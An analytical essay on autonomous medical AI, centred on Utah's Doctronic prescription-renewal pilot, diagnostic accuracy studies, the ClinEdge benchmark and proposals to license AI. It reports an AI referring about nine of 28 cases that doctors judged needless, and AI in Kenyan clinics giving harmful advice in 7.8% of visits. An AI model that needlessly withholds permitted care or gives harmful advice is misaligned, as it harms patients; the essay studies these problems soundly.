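Each added disease brings its own false alarms, even though adding one looks like the smallest step because the software still only refers patients. Suppose the specificity is 95% for every disease and the errors are independent. The software then wrongly flags 5% of healthy people when it looks for one disease, 23% for five and 40% for ten. Each disease also needs its own test of the software before launch.

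Letting a system discharge patients, as DERM does, is a bigger step because those patients are not due for another screen. Letting it decide treatment is a bigger step still, because its decision takes effect without a specialist examining the patient first.

### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Few health systems have let AI go that far. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in late 2025 for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), and found that products sold as autonomous agents worked under near-total human oversight. Utah began testing an exception in January 2026. Its residents can ask a chatbot made by the telehealth company Doctronic to renew their prescriptions.

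US law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive some of its own rules for a limited test. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant a waiver alone, and the agency that regulates the profession must also sign. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement ran for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

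The chatbot can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The agreement lists about 190 drugs the chatbot may renew, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system then checks a national pharmacy database, and if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the chatbot asks whether the drug is working and asks about any side effects, new illnesses, recent laboratory tests, allergies and other medicines. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

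Human review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases. That would be a much weaker test, since doctors would review about 100 patients' renewals rather than 1,000.

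Even the agreement's patient numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and each patient makes one request, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 patients would include no dangerous renewal, and a 29% chance that the first 1,250 would include none. The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not the figure it has to reach before moving on.

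### Who answers for a bad renewal

Patients in the pilot keep their right to sue. Doctronic must cover the state agencies' costs if someone brings a claim, but the agreement does not require it to carry malpractice insurance. The licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. In phase 3, most renewals could therefore name a doctor who never saw the case and whose licence is not at risk.

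After launch, the state found a further problem in Doctronic's public terms. They said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). The office proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. It would have been better to settle this before the first patient used the system.

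### Missing records and risky drugs

The pharmacy database shows which medicines a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show her kidney function, blood pressure or recent diagnoses. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free telehealth visit. It recommended only that the company encourage patients to accept one of these, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a requirement might exclude them.

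The memorandum's other main reason is less convincing. It argues that health records would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results before releasing three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. All four drugs were on the list, so for some patients Doctronic needed information that the pharmacy database lacks.

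The office also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that several drugs have since come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

For the three clot-preventing drugs, the office wants the chatbot to ask about bleeding, possible signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Similarly, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue in *Designing for Doubt* (2026) that software should pause when a specific requirement is missing, state what is missing and hand the case over if it can't resolve the problem. A rule like this is easier to audit than the software's own judgement of whether a case is complex.

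Passing a case to a doctor can still be unsafe. An unnecessary eye referral takes up an afternoon, but a patient who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting for a doctor could have a stroke. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. It also notes that covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. This comparison is fair, but it supports the pilot only if the chatbot does at least as well as those doctors.

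### The first results

Utah published five months of phase 1 results in May 2026. For every 100 requests, according to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor found most of those renewals acceptable, which left about two that neither doctor approved. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in about nine of the 28 cases it referred.

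The published 97% agreement rate is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. Both doctors worked for Doctronic. They also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. Eye studies have the same weakness when the graders see only the photographs the software analyzed. The state has begun an independent review, which will be more useful if the reviewers also talk to some patients or see their full records.

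The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

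These results justify continuing the pilot with a doctor approving each renewal, but they don't show what would happen without a doctor's approval. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If the company does this, the first phase should start again, because the earlier reviews were of a more cautious system. The company hopes to add drugs later, possibly including injectables.

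Meanwhile, Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that Utah had approved three more pilots by October, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that they cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The outside evaluators should fix one weakness of the Doctronic results. But Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months after launch, so the state had little or no evidence about unsupervised renewals when it approved systems that may do more.

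### Diagnosing patients with any complaint

A system that handles any patient with any complaint lacks nearly everything that makes eye screening manageable. One study of an autonomous primary care system nevertheless reported that its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, object that this figure covers only cases where the system's confidence exceeded a set threshold. The match rate was 87.0% among the excluded cases.

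That objection is only partly fair. Withholding doubtful answers is a form of abstention, and the filter removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the right one. As with eye photographs, the important questions are how many patients the filter rejects and who sees those patients.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem. The study included visits about a single issue in which the clinician had reached a fairly definite diagnosis. A clinic can ask about blurred vision before it photographs a patient's eyes, but it can't know before a consultation that the diagnosis will be clear. The 96.3% therefore applies to patients a clinic couldn't reliably identify in advance. It also measures agreement on the most likely diagnosis, so a system could score well and still fail to rule out a rarer, more dangerous one.

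Sivanathan and colleagues think the main danger is information that the patient never mentions. They cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which researchers cut the patient's history to 20% of its full content. The models recognised in only 13.8% of these cases that they could not yet decide, compared with 5.2% when the history was complete. Newer models may do better. A buyer can test any system in a similar way by removing key facts and counting how often it asks for them.

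### Hard cases in ClinEdge

In October 2026, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan reported in *ClinEdge* how seven general-purpose AI systems did on 32 real cases, nearly all involving orthopaedics or radiology. They chose only cases with a feature they expected to mislead the systems, such as an easily overlooked second fracture. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of 19 doctors checked the grades.

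| System | Cases passed, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (Think Deeper) | 8 |
| Sarvam 105B | 8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 |
| Perplexity Sonar 2.0 | 7 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 5 |
| DeepSeek Vision | 5 |

Together the systems passed 47 of 224 attempts (21%), and all seven failed the same 11 cases. The differences between the systems' scores could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer stronger models, so these scores do not show what current systems can do. They also do not estimate the error rate in ordinary practice, because the cases were deliberately hard. Scores from doctors seeing the same cases for the first time would make the 21% easier to interpret.

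How the systems failed is more informative than their pass rate. The wrong answers included no sign of doubt, so a clinic could not have used their wording to decide which cases needed a doctor. On one hip X-ray, all seven systems missed the same second fracture. A second AI system's opinion may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

The form of the question also affected the results. Seven systems answered six cases both as multiple-choice and as open questions, and in 16 of the 42 pairs of results, the system passed one version and failed the other. On one neck case, only one system passed the multiple-choice version, while all seven passed the open one. Eye software avoids this problem because nobody has to word a question. A clinic that uses a general-purpose model could reduce the problem by using the same prompt every time and testing the model with that exact prompt.

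### A test for which results can stand

Hospitals need a way to choose which diagnoses to accept without review, and Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. A small AI model collects the history and test results and makes a diagnosis. Then, with its diagnosis and reasoning hidden, the same model scores whether that evidence is sufficient for any diagnosis. The system accepts the diagnoses in roughly the higher-scoring half of cases and sends the other cases to a clinician.

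Before use, the hospital tests the system on its own patients' cases. It lets the accepted diagnoses stand only if the lower confidence limit for their accuracy is at least 95%. If the limit is lower, the hospital can run each consultation five times and accept only diagnoses on which the runs agree. If the limit is still below 95%, a clinician reviews every diagnosis.

On 551 cases covering seven common acute conditions, the model was right 84% of the time overall and 98.9% in the half it accepted, which contained only three of its 88 errors. On cases from many specialties, the procedure sent every case to clinicians. It did the same when imaging was missing, because the model tended to repeat a wrong diagnosis and the extra runs did not help.

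These were stored cases, and one of the two lead researchers works for a medical device company, so the method still needs a trial with patients. A single 95% target also counts all errors equally, though a missed appendicitis is worse than a mislabelled stomach upset. A hospital could set separate limits for dangerous conditions. Still, unlike Utah's agreement, the procedure has a numerical pass mark that the hospital sets before it sees the results.

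### Widening in stages, keeping a clinician or licensing AI

Utah's officials want to widen the chatbot's authority in steps. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must show consistent safety in one phase before the next begins, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, calls the pilot a "measured step". Supporters should change their minds if independent reviewers find dangerous renewals that Doctronic's doctors approved, or if hospitals start treating patients harmed by them. The state could make its commitment to these limits credible by publishing how many such cases would stop the pilot.

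The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wants a clinician to authorise every renewal. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after launch. They argued that each refill needs a fresh assessment, because patients can otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians also opposes renewals without a doctor's review at the time, and argues that agreement rates alone cannot show that the AI is safe to work independently.

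The doctors are right about agreement rates, but review by a clinician is not a reliable safeguard either. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed that advice at least partly in 59% of those cases, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. A doctor who approves hundreds of AI renewals a week may catch few of the errors.

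A randomised trial could test whether a doctor's approval makes renewals safer. Half of the patients would get renewals that a doctor had approved first, and the other half would get the AI's decision directly. Researchers would count emergency visits, serious side effects and gaps in treatment in both groups. If 1% of patients normally have a serious problem, the trial would need about 4,900 people in each group to rule out a rise to 1.5%, far more than the 1,250 in Utah's first two phases. A good result would be strong evidence for dropping advance review of renewals for the drugs in the trial, but not for other drugs.

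Others want to license AI systems as states license doctors, but for different reasons. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as doctors' years of training and testing. He thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before launch. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, has written a template bill for licensing AI medical services. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills, many based on that template. The institute's health policy director attributes resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears.

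A licence would be useful if it gave a public body the power to test, restrict and suspend a system. But doctors change slowly and have trained under supervision, while a software update can change how a system treats every patient overnight. An AI licence would therefore have to apply to a particular version and set of tasks, with new tests after major changes. That would be close to Utah's staged agreement with a proper pass mark added.

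The case for licensing also depends on whether the licensing test predicts safety in practice. A regulator could check this by testing several systems and then comparing their rates of harmful error among similar patients. If the higher-scoring systems do not make fewer of these errors, a licence based on the scores would mostly give patients false reassurance.
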